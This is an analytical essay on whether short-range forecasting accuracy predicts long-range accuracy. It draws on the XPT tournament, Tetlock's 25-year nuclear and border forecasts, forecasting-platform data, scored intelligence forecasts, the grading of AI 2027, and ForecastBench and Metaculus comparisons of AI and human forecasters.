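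Some of the disagreement may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and extinction risk is a central concern of that movement. The experts were also more likely to drop out (51% against 19%). Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format as well. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten most of what he knew about the question.

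Argument had failed to settle the matter, so the obvious next step was to see which side forecast better.

### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

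Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The result therefore reflects less badly on the participants than it might seem to, because forecasting 0% every time will often score better than giving the exact probabilities, as with the ten disasters earlier. But these questions still don't give a leader evidence of insight, because predicting no change does so well on them.

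The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat trend extrapolation. Averaging helps when people err in different directions, so a leader with several advisors should probably combine their forecasts before trying to identify the best one.

### Accuracy and beliefs about 2100

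The institute then sorted participants into quarters by short-range accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The best forecasters did not give much lower estimates than the worst, so the comparison did not provide a reason to worry less. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was significant. The institute concludes that short-range accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-range assessments are most credible.

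The tournament can't show whether short-range skill carries over to long horizons, because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. It compares short-range accuracy with long-range opinions, whereas the correlation *r* discussed earlier is between accuracy at one horizon and accuracy at another.

A leader can sometimes use short-range accuracy to tell whom to believe about a long-range risk even when accuracy has no correlation with the level of the estimates. Suppose the true risk is 5%, accurate short-range forecasters all say 5%, and inaccurate ones are evenly split between 1% and 25%. The low and high estimates are each off by a factor of five, so on a logarithmic scale they average to 5%, the same as the accurate forecasters' estimate, and the correlation is zero. Closer agreement among accurate forecasters might be a better sign of useful skill, although they could also share a mistake.

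The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate link between accuracy and risk estimates. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be significant at the 5% level, or about 0.19 if only the roughly 110 people who stayed to the end count. The XPT's participants were mostly good forecasters. If the correlation were 0.4 among forecasters in general, and skill varied only half as much among the participants, the correlation among them would be about 0.21. If luck then accounted for half the variation in their scores on 38 questions, the observed correlation would fall to about 0.15, so the tournament could easily have missed a link of some practical importance.

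Noise in the risk estimates would shrink the correlation further. In a survey of the public, asking for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage lowered the answers by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee commenting on the announcement thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this, which is plausible, but we don't know how much less. The near-zero correlations are also not independent findings, because people who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease too.

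Even a much larger tournament would have a more basic problem. The original report found that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two camps make the same short-range forecasts, no short-range outcome can be evidence for one over the other. The same could be true of two sanctions advisors who agree about oil revenue but disagree about what the ruler's successor will do.

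### The surprise about AI

Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions asked about standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across dozens of subjects), and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). A fourth asked when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that level in July 2025.

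| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results clearly weren't independent, since the surprisingly fast improvement of language models affected all four. Counted as a single event, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by a factor of about three. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would show that the experts had given the whole set about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did, which would be strong evidence for the experts.

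The experts were also more optimistic about technologies that advanced more slowly than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. One simple explanation is that experts expect technologies in their own fields to advance quickly, and AI did. This would also help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

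Later forecasts again underestimated AI progress. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checks many of its forecasts, including his own as a panelist. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that experts underestimated it less. He predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most panelists made. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

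Expertise in the field did not guarantee accurate forecasts either. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

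### Should one miss lower trust everywhere?

A leader who sees that superforecasters were wrong about AI might trust them less about AI, or less about everything. The right response depends on why they were wrong. Not knowing how developers train language models would have little effect on their forecasts about oil tankers, but a general tendency to expect too little change would matter for almost any ten-year plan.

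The XPT results are evidence against a general habit of expecting too little change, since the same groups expected too much change in hydrogen and carbon capture. Todd attributes some of his own errors to adding gains in AI performance when he should have multiplied them. If a benchmark score doubles from 2% to 4%, the equivalent step from 10% on a steady trend is to 20%, not 12%. He also put too much weight on the chance that a recent acceleration would fade. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. A forecasting score from before such a correction is weaker evidence of the forecaster's current skill, as is an AI advisor's score from before its developer replaced the model.

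Success in one subject can also fail to carry over to others. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) gives the example of *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known scenario of AI's future. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, but its forecasts about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo argues that people built strong reputations by taking steady growth curves seriously, and that this method either can't be applied to political change or gives the wrong answer. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. These crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

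It therefore makes sense to score each subject separately and count a miss mostly against the subject where it happened. But subjects affect each other more over longer horizons. Someone who underestimates AI can still forecast next year's employment well, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by late 2026. An error about AI could spoil a forecast of employment in 2036, or a ten-year forecast about missiles if AI makes them much easier to design.

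### Scoring people before anything resolves

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to recognise good forecasters sooner. Proxy scoring replaces the unknown outcome with the consensus of other forecasters. In the usual version, a person who says *p* when the consensus is *c* gets a penalty of (*p* − *c*)².

Scoring advisors against the consensus can work better than it sounds, because it removes the luck in whether each event happens. In the earlier example, events have a true chance of 70%, one advisor says 70% and another says 60%. Telling them apart by outcomes takes about 340 questions. Suppose they are instead scored against a consensus that is typically off by ten points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The difference between their penalties still averages 0.01, but its standard deviation drops from about 0.09 to 0.02, so about 16 questions are enough.

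That saving depends on the errors in the consensus cancelling out. If the consensus is 60% every time, the proxy score favours the wrong advisor, and asking more questions only makes the mistake look more certain. The proxy score would also have favoured the wrong advisor on the Olympiad question. Measured against the superforecasters' 2.3%, a forecast of 2% gets a penalty of almost zero and a forecast of 30% gets 0.077. Once AI reached gold-medal level, the Brier scores for those forecasts were 0.96 and 0.49 respectively.

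Atanasov and Himmelstein sort the known signs of forecasting skill into five families, ranked roughly by how strongly they are related to it: measures based on actual outcomes, agreement with peers, behaviour on the platform (such as how often people update), psychological tests, and subject expertise (including credentials and tests of knowledge). Agreement with peers is therefore a useful sign of skill among the people studied, most of whom were forecasting questions about the next year or so. It is much harder to check whether this holds for questions about 2100.

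A tournament could also combine real outcomes with the consensus, scoring resolved questions against their outcomes and the rest against the consensus until they resolve. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) aim to find skilled forecasters faster this way in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*. The combined score becomes harder to game as more questions resolve, but at first it depends entirely on the consensus, and a ten-year question is scored against the consensus for all ten years.

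In reciprocal scoring, the organiser splits forecasters into two separate groups and pays each person for accurately predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to think hard and get close to the truth, the best way to predict its median is to work out the truth. But forecasters earn most by repeating conventional wisdom if they expect the other group to do the same.

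Any payment for agreement encourages forecasters to match the crowd. Under the squared penalty, a forecaster does best by reporting the consensus they expect. Someone with evidence that the crowd lacks will lose money by using it, even though a leader needs that person's forecast. One precaution is to pay only for accuracy on actual outcomes and use agreement privately to decide whose forecasts to study first.

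The XPT offers a small test of this kind of early sign. In 2023, the institute reported that the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction risk from every source. Two years later, participants' accuracy on real events gave no similar reason to favor the lower estimates. Predicting people's views and predicting events may be different skills, or the later test may have been too weak to detect a link.

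Even researchers can confuse a forecast of how a panel will judge an outcome with the probability of that outcome. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes an item that asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the description of AI progress. The published report presented the answers as if they were the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 30% of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 30%.

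For AI advisors, the choice of peers matters even more, because copies of one model tend to share its mistakes. A developer who used agreement as a training signal would teach the advisor to repeat what other models say.

### Newer panels and the questions for 2030

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a later survey in which the median forecasts for 2025 benchmark scores were mostly close. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad result such as extinction. These results don't establish a link between accuracy and worry about AI, because a survey in which nearly everyone holds similar views can't show that people with those views forecast better than others. An accurate forecast of next year's test scores also doesn't show whether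 the systems will be dangerous.

LEAP is better suited to this comparison because its panelists disagree. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to identify the panelists who were most accurate on questions such as coding benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics. Like the XPT, this would relate accuracy to opinions, but LEAP's panel keeps answering new rounds of questions. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the eighth wave, which asked again, a year after the first wave, about AI's impact on society by 2040. With enough waves, researchers could check whether each group's long-range forecasts keep moving in the same direction, which would suggest that the group is underreacting to news.

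Another approach is to find short-range questions on which the two camps should give different forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 while the others gave 0.12%. They worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. The answers could favour one side's reasoning even if both sides had equally good general forecasting records.

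AI systems can answer long lists of forecasting questions cheaply. They now match or beat top humans on traditional ones, but Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this performance declines on other kinds.

The XPT's forecasts will become more useful in 2030, when the next batch of questions resolves. The institute plans to compare each participant's accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050 to see how accuracy at one horizon relates to accuracy at another. One question for 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%, so a "yes" would count heavily in the experts' favour.

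The questions about disaster itself will probably reveal much less. If one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 1%, the absence of a catastrophe by then favours the first by a factor of only 1.009.

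## Long-range forecasts old enough to be scored

Probabilities that people wrote down decades ago can be scored now. Few such records exist, and the best comes from Tetlock's earlier research on political experts. Most forecasts in that project covered one to five years, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked small groups to forecast 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues scored them.

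### Nuclear weapons and borders

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. The forecasts were cumulative, so an event in year three counted towards the 5-, 10- and 25-year results. Participants counted as experts on a subject if they said they had worked on it professionally. There were four nuclear weapons experts in 1988, and eleven nuclear weapons experts and nine border experts in 1997.

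Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, but participants spent only about a minute on each country. They also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding any chance below 5% down to zero. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. This does little harm to Brier scores, but the researchers counted each zero as 1% when calculating log scores, to avoid infinitely bad ones.

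| Subject and horizon | Events that happened | Brier: "no change" | Brier: base rate | Brier: non-experts | Brier: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 1 of 42 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 4 of 42 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 5 of 42 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 4 of 40 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 5 of 40 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
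| Borders, 25 years | 9 of 40 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The base-rate column is a demanding baseline because it uses the share of events that happened in each period, which nobody could have known in advance.

Across all three horizons, nuclear experts had an average score of 0.034 and non-experts 0.057, where lower is better. On borders, experts did slightly worse than non-experts, at 0.097 against 0.092, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The nuclear experts' lead came mostly from better distinguishing the countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. Experts gave an average forecast of 72% for countries that went nuclear within 25 years and 9% for the others, compared with 52% and 13% from non-experts. This is decent evidence that some people can forecast some political events 25 years ahead, which a few sceptics had called impossible.

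Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy at every horizon, and the gain was largest at 25 years.

### Does an early lead last?

Accuracy declined 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons, with the Brier score worsening by about 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 a year on nuclear weapons. Borders were also the subject where expertise gave no advantage at short range. If this pattern were general, a leader could test an advisor on one-year questions about missiles and, if it beat well-informed generalists, put more trust in its ten-year forecasts about missiles.

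Two subjects are too few to establish such a rule. If an early advantage had no connection to a slow decline, the subject with the advantage would still have the slower decline half the time. Even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 would require about 16 subjects to reach the usual 5% significance level. The ratio of 2.5 is also rough, since it comes from two rounded numbers and could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7.

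The experts' early lead over the non-experts depends largely on one event. Pakistan's 1998 test was the only nuclear event within five years of a forecast. In 1997 the experts had given Pakistan a 58% chance on average and the non-experts 38%, and that one country accounts for more than half of the experts' five-year lead. After five years the experts had no lead over the baselines, because predicting no change also scored 0.02.

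A leader who had checked both subjects against the base rate after five years would have drawn the wrong conclusion. At that point, border forecasters were ahead of the base rate by 0.03 and nuclear experts had no lead. By 25 years, the border forecasters' lead had fallen to 0.02, while the nuclear experts' had grown to 0.05. The nuclear experts' lead grew because there had been almost nothing for them to get right in the first five years, not because they had become more far-sighted.

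The horizons also overlap. Because the forecasts were cumulative, someone who rated Pakistan highly in 1997 got credit for it at 5, 10 and 25 years. Only one of the five nuclear events came more than ten years after the forecast (North Korea's 2006 test, for the 1988 group), compared with four of the nine border changes. Some of the faster decline on borders may reflect this larger number of late events. Experts on nuclear weapons still had to judge which countries would stay non-nuclear for the whole 25 years, so their long-range forecasts were a partial test.

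Expertise can't fully explain the slower decline either. Between 5 and 25 years, non-experts' scores on nuclear weapons worsened by 0.05, while experts' and non-experts' scores on borders each worsened by 0.09. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering needed for a bomb follows better-understood principles than the politics behind border changes. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the subject of a forecast is more important than the forecaster's early record. A missile programme involves both kinds of knowledge. Whether the sanctioned country can build an engine is an engineering question, but whether the ruler's successor will want one looks more like the questions about borders.

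All these comparisons are between groups, and the published results don't include *r*, the correlation between individuals' short-range and long-range skill. With cumulative forecasts, that correlation would be too high, because the same events would count toward both the short-range and long-range scores.

The study suggests a check a leader can run on the first day. If the yearly risk is constant and each year is independent, a 10% chance over five years implies 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their forecasts for later dates by less than this formula requires. Nuclear experts came closest to matching the formula. An advisor that says 10% for five years and 15% for 25 may have a good reason, such as a danger that will soon pass, but the leader should ask what it is.

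### Histories that nearly happened

With so few events, the experts' lead might depend on accidents of history, so Tetlock and colleagues changed some outcomes and scored the forecasts again. They first asked colleagues which alternatives to the real history of 1997 to 2022 were at least moderately plausible. On nuclear weapons, only an Iranian bomb qualified. Counting Iran as a nuclear power slightly increased the experts' lead, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Adding bombs in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya reduced it to 0.36. On borders, experts and non-experts still did not differ significantly when Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan was counted as having seceded.

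These checks make it less likely that one lucky break produced the nuclear result. But they cover only the alternatives the researchers thought of, and a different alternative would have reversed the ranking. In 1997, participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear experts averaged 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the others averaged 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the experts scored better. If one had happened by 2007, the experts' Brier score over the two horizons would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

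The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years ahead: 29% and 30% by 2047, and 40% and 42% by 2097. Knowing which group forecast better over 25 years therefore doesn't help anyone choose between their longer-range forecasts.

### Accuracy by horizon on public platforms

Forecasting websites have far more data, though over shorter periods. In Charles Dillon's analysis for Rethink Priorities, forecasts on PredictionBook scored better at longer horizons, the opposite of what one would expect. The average Brier score was 0.162 for horizons under a year and for one to three years, 0.149 for three to five years, and 0.140 beyond five. On Metaculus, scores for the community's combined forecasts on 798 questions worsened slightly, from 0.151 for horizons under a year to about 0.17 for longer ones.

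PredictionBook's long-range questions were probably easier, so users' better (lower) scores on them don't show that they predict the distant future better than the near future. Dillon also calculated the score each group of forecasts would get if its probabilities were perfectly calibrated, and that fell from 0.138 to 0.118, nearly as much as the actual score. People gave more extreme probabilities on the long-range questions, mostly low ones, and most of those events didn't happen.

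An invented example shows how much the mix of questions can matter. Suppose an advisor's Brier score on border questions is 0.02 at one year and 0.05 at ten, and its score on oil prices is 0.20 at one year and 0.25 at ten. Its scores are worse at ten years on both subjects. But if oil makes up 90% of its one-year questions and 10% of its ten-year questions, with borders making up the rest, its overall average improves from 0.18 at one year to 0.07 at ten.

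*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, compares forecasts within each question as well as across questions. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was close to zero on both sites. Within a single question, forecasts made nearer the end were generally more accurate, as one would expect, since forecasters have more information by then. The within-question comparison avoids mixing easy and hard questions, but it can't show whether the people who forecast best one year ahead also forecast best ten years ahead.

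niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than chance. For the same PredictionBook forecasts, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days. Extrapolating from short horizons clearly isn't reliable when the choice of curve matters this much, and the same caution applies to Tetlock and colleagues' own projection that nuclear experts would still beat a constant 50% after a century.

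On both sites, events happened less often than people predicted, and the gap was larger for forecasts that looked further ahead. The same may be true of forecasts about longer strategies. Dillon fitted a rough correction to the forecasts of more active PredictionBook users, which turns a 60% forecast into about 55% for horizons under a year and about 41% beyond five years. He doesn't recommend applying it elsewhere. The pattern partly reflects how people word questions, since most asked whether some particular thing would happen. The sanctions advisor's forecast of a 60% chance that the missile programme ends is also about whether a particular thing will happen.

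Data from the Good Judgment Project bear more directly on whether forecasting skill lasts at longer horizons. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser's review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reproduces a chart of how well forecasters separated events that happened from those that didn't at different times before a question closed. About 375 days ahead, ordinary participants did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and about as well as they did at 125 days. So people chosen for accuracy on mostly short questions kept their lead at the longest horizon available. But that horizon was only about a year, and most of the project's forecasts covered one to six months, so the longest questions were a small and possibly unusual group.

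### Why older exercises teach so little

Muehlhauser looked for a large archive of old long-range forecasts and concluded that it is hard to learn much of value from these forecasts, even though governments and companies have been commissioning forecasts of the year 2000 and beyond since at least the 1960s.

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 reads "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988", with no definition of "reliable". Others are precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. The two sources that researchers found for the true figure differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration.

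Even a precise forecast with a probability needs a baseline, and few of the old exercises allow one. Forecasters often had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known studies ever checked it. When one method did better than another, the design rarely showed why. He also commissioned a new study of long-range forecasts, knowing that it would share several of these problems, and its results were difficult to learn from. The new study treated every statement as a prediction of when something would first happen, which led to odd verdicts on forecasts that weren't about timing.

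A leader can avoid most of these failures by recording an AI advisor's ten-year forecasts now, with probabilities, resolution criteria, a baseline and a date for checking them. Muehlhauser's remaining worry is harder to fix. He was unsure how far results from other people's forecasts applied to forecasts by his own organisation's staff, who wrote them quickly and often on subjects with no clear base rate. In ten years, a leader will be similarly unsure how far an old AI model's results apply to its replacement.

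### Scored intelligence forecasts

Government analysts write for the readers that strategic advice is meant to serve, and their forecasts are occasionally scored. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian analysts covering the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that a country would decide to start a war within six months. Two outside experts later judged what had happened.

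The average Brier score was 0.074, and 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Discrimination was 76% of the maximum possible, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Tetlock's earlier research. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

The comparison with Tetlock's experts is less impressive than it looks, because the analysts chose what to forecast and how to word it. They worded some forecasts as things that would happen and others as things that wouldn't. If nothing changes in any of 100 situations, and an analyst words half the forecasts as "this will continue" and half as "this will end", someone who always predicts no change gets perfect discrimination. Mandel and Barnes did not compare the analysts with a no-change rule, so some of the 76% could come from easy questions.

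In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) examined whether the forecasts scored well because they were easy. They converted terms such as "likely" in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found very good calibration and discrimination. The reports' key judgments were as accurate as their other forecasts, which is evidence against trivial topics explaining the scores. But a key judgment could still be easy to get right, such as a forecast that a regime will survive the year.

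Although these analysts worked on strategy, their forecasts reached only about a year ahead. In the 2014 study, accuracy did not differ significantly between horizons under six months and those from six months to a year. That is mildly encouraging for a leader checking an advisor's first year, but it is not evidence about year eight. The study also left out conditional judgments, which made up 15% of the judgments in the reports and are the kind most relevant to choosing a policy. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were too vague to score clearly, and giving those partial credit raised the Brier score to 0.090.

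The analysts were too cautious, especially on important subjects. When they gave something a 75% chance, for example, the best simple correction was to read it as 90%. Such corrections reduced the typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. However, Dillon's rough correction for PredictionBook forecasts beyond five years turns 75% into about 54%. These were different people answering different questions, but a leader who finds an advisor's one-year forecasts too cautious shouldn't assume that its ten-year forecasts are too.

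### Grading AI 2027 partway through

A scenario can also be graded before the period it covers has ended. The research group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario describes AI systems automating programming at a leading AI company in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence later that year. It includes many details about 2025 and 2026, and the group has been checking them.

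In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo graded a scenario they had helped write. They estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual result Lifland and Kokotajlo counted was 74.5%.

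An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), called reality "remarkably close" to the same prediction because a new model scored 82% at the end of September. Both verdicts are defensible, since AI had made less than a fifth of the predicted gain by mid-2025, but a model came within three points of the target about a month late. The scenario gave levels and dates instead of probabilities, so we can't use a Brier score to decide between the verdicts.

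The overall grade depends just as much on choices made afterwards. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. The group's original graph of how long a programming task AI could complete also contained an error. Progress on this measure was at 66% of the pace in the original graph but 104% of the pace in the corrected version.

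In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. By then the group had dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, so it isn't clear how much of the rise reflects faster progress. The update also recorded a clear miss, because the group saw no sign that China's government had brought the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, as it does in the scenario.

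The grades are most useful for revising dates. Publication came about 21 months before the start of 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start of the takeoff to late 2027. Applying the same factor to the takeoff itself stretches it from one year to about a year and a half, but this step has much less support. The takeoff is supposed to happen because AI systems speed up AI research, and this effect was still small in 2025. Someone who expected steady progress and no takeoff could have predicted much the same revenue and test scores for that year, in which case those results aren't evidence for one view over the other. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that even the data for all of 2026 would probably not make anyone highly confident about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

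The most informative early sign would be how much AI already speeds up AI research, which the scenario put at 1.9 times by the end of 2026. It is also one of the hardest to measure. Even for programming alone, the estimates cited in the August update range from 1.04 times, in a study by the evaluation organisation METR, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. The grade on this prediction also changed partly because the group lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario.

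## Public scoring of AI forecasters

Few old long-range forecasts can now be scored, and people made nearly all of them. AI systems are building up much larger records, because one system can answer hundreds of questions in a day. The two main public programmes that compare AI systems with skilled humans are ForecastBench and a series of contests on Metaculus. A leader choosing an AI advisor would naturally look at both.

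### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute releases a new set of ForecastBench questions every two weeks. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions with no known answer on the day forecasts are due, so no system's training data can contain the outcome.

Software generates half of the questions by filling in templates from data series on conflicts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia records. One question was whether the Philippines would have more riots in a given 30-day period than its recent average. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One of these was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by a certain date. Development teams get the questions only 24 hours before the deadline.

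The institute adjusts Brier scores for difficulty and gives market questions and data-series questions equal total weight. By August 2026, the superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 resolved data-series questions, so each market question counted about nine times as much as each data-series question. A new system enters the main ranking only after 50 days, because early scores are unstable. According to *The copier line*, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days stay there.

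### Which horizons have resolved

Each data-series question asks for eight probabilities, at horizons from a week to ten years. The first round was in July 2024. Cassi AI's system, which attracted the most attention in 2026, has an entry dated 10 May 2026.

| Horizon | First answers for July 2024 forecasters | First answers for Cassi's system |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | July 2024 | May 2026 |
| 30 days | August 2024 | June 2026 |
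| 90 days | October 2024 | August 2026 |
| 180 days | January 2025 | November 2026 |
| 1 year | July 2025 | May 2027 |
| 3 years | July 2027 | May 2029 |
| 5 years | July 2029 | May 2031 |
| 10 years | July 2034 | May 2036 |

When the institute announced likely parity with superforecasters on 16 July 2026, Cassi's data-series score could cover only forecasts a week or a month ahead. Its market score covered questions that had resolved within 67 days.

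Each market question takes a single forecast and resolves when the original site settles it. Some run for years, such as the question of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, but most of those that have resolved are shorter. Of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters answered in July 2024, 33 were still open two years later.

On data-series questions, the ranking is therefore evidence of forecasting skill only up to a year ahead. Market questions extend further, and at least one from July 2024 took about two years to resolve. For the newest systems, both kinds of question cover only a few months. The three-year answers should be much more useful to a leader, because researchers can then compare the same forecasters' scores at one year and three years to estimate *r*, the correlation between short-range and long-range skill, directly. But the AI forecasts in that comparison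 will come from 2024 models such as GPT-4o, and the grant that Karger and colleagues acknowledge funds the benchmark until at least mid-2027, about when those answers start to arrive.

### From a clear gap to a near tie

In the first round, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The best AI model scored 0.122, about the same as the median forecast of 500 members of the public. By October 2025, the best model's difficulty-adjusted score was 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected AI to match superforecasters in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* moved the projected date to May 2027.

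The tie came sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median in July 2026. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The other systems' p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These figures are consistent with a tie, but a modest real gap in accuracy could easily produce them too.

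Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgement about one-off events, whereas AI systems have a natural advantage in looking up data and working out base rates. It cautions that the evidence fits parity with superforecasters better than an AI lead.

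The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but had published no results from it by early December.

### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by giving people and AI systems, or bots, the same questions at about the same time. In the spring 2026 contest, ten of its Pro forecasters, whom it picks for their records on the site, answered the same 99 questions as the bots. The Pros had three days for each question and could talk to each other. The bots had only the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then compared the Pros' combined forecasts with those of the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

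The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given to an event that happened, if the Pros had given it 70%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
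|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Autumn 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Spring 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | 69.1% |
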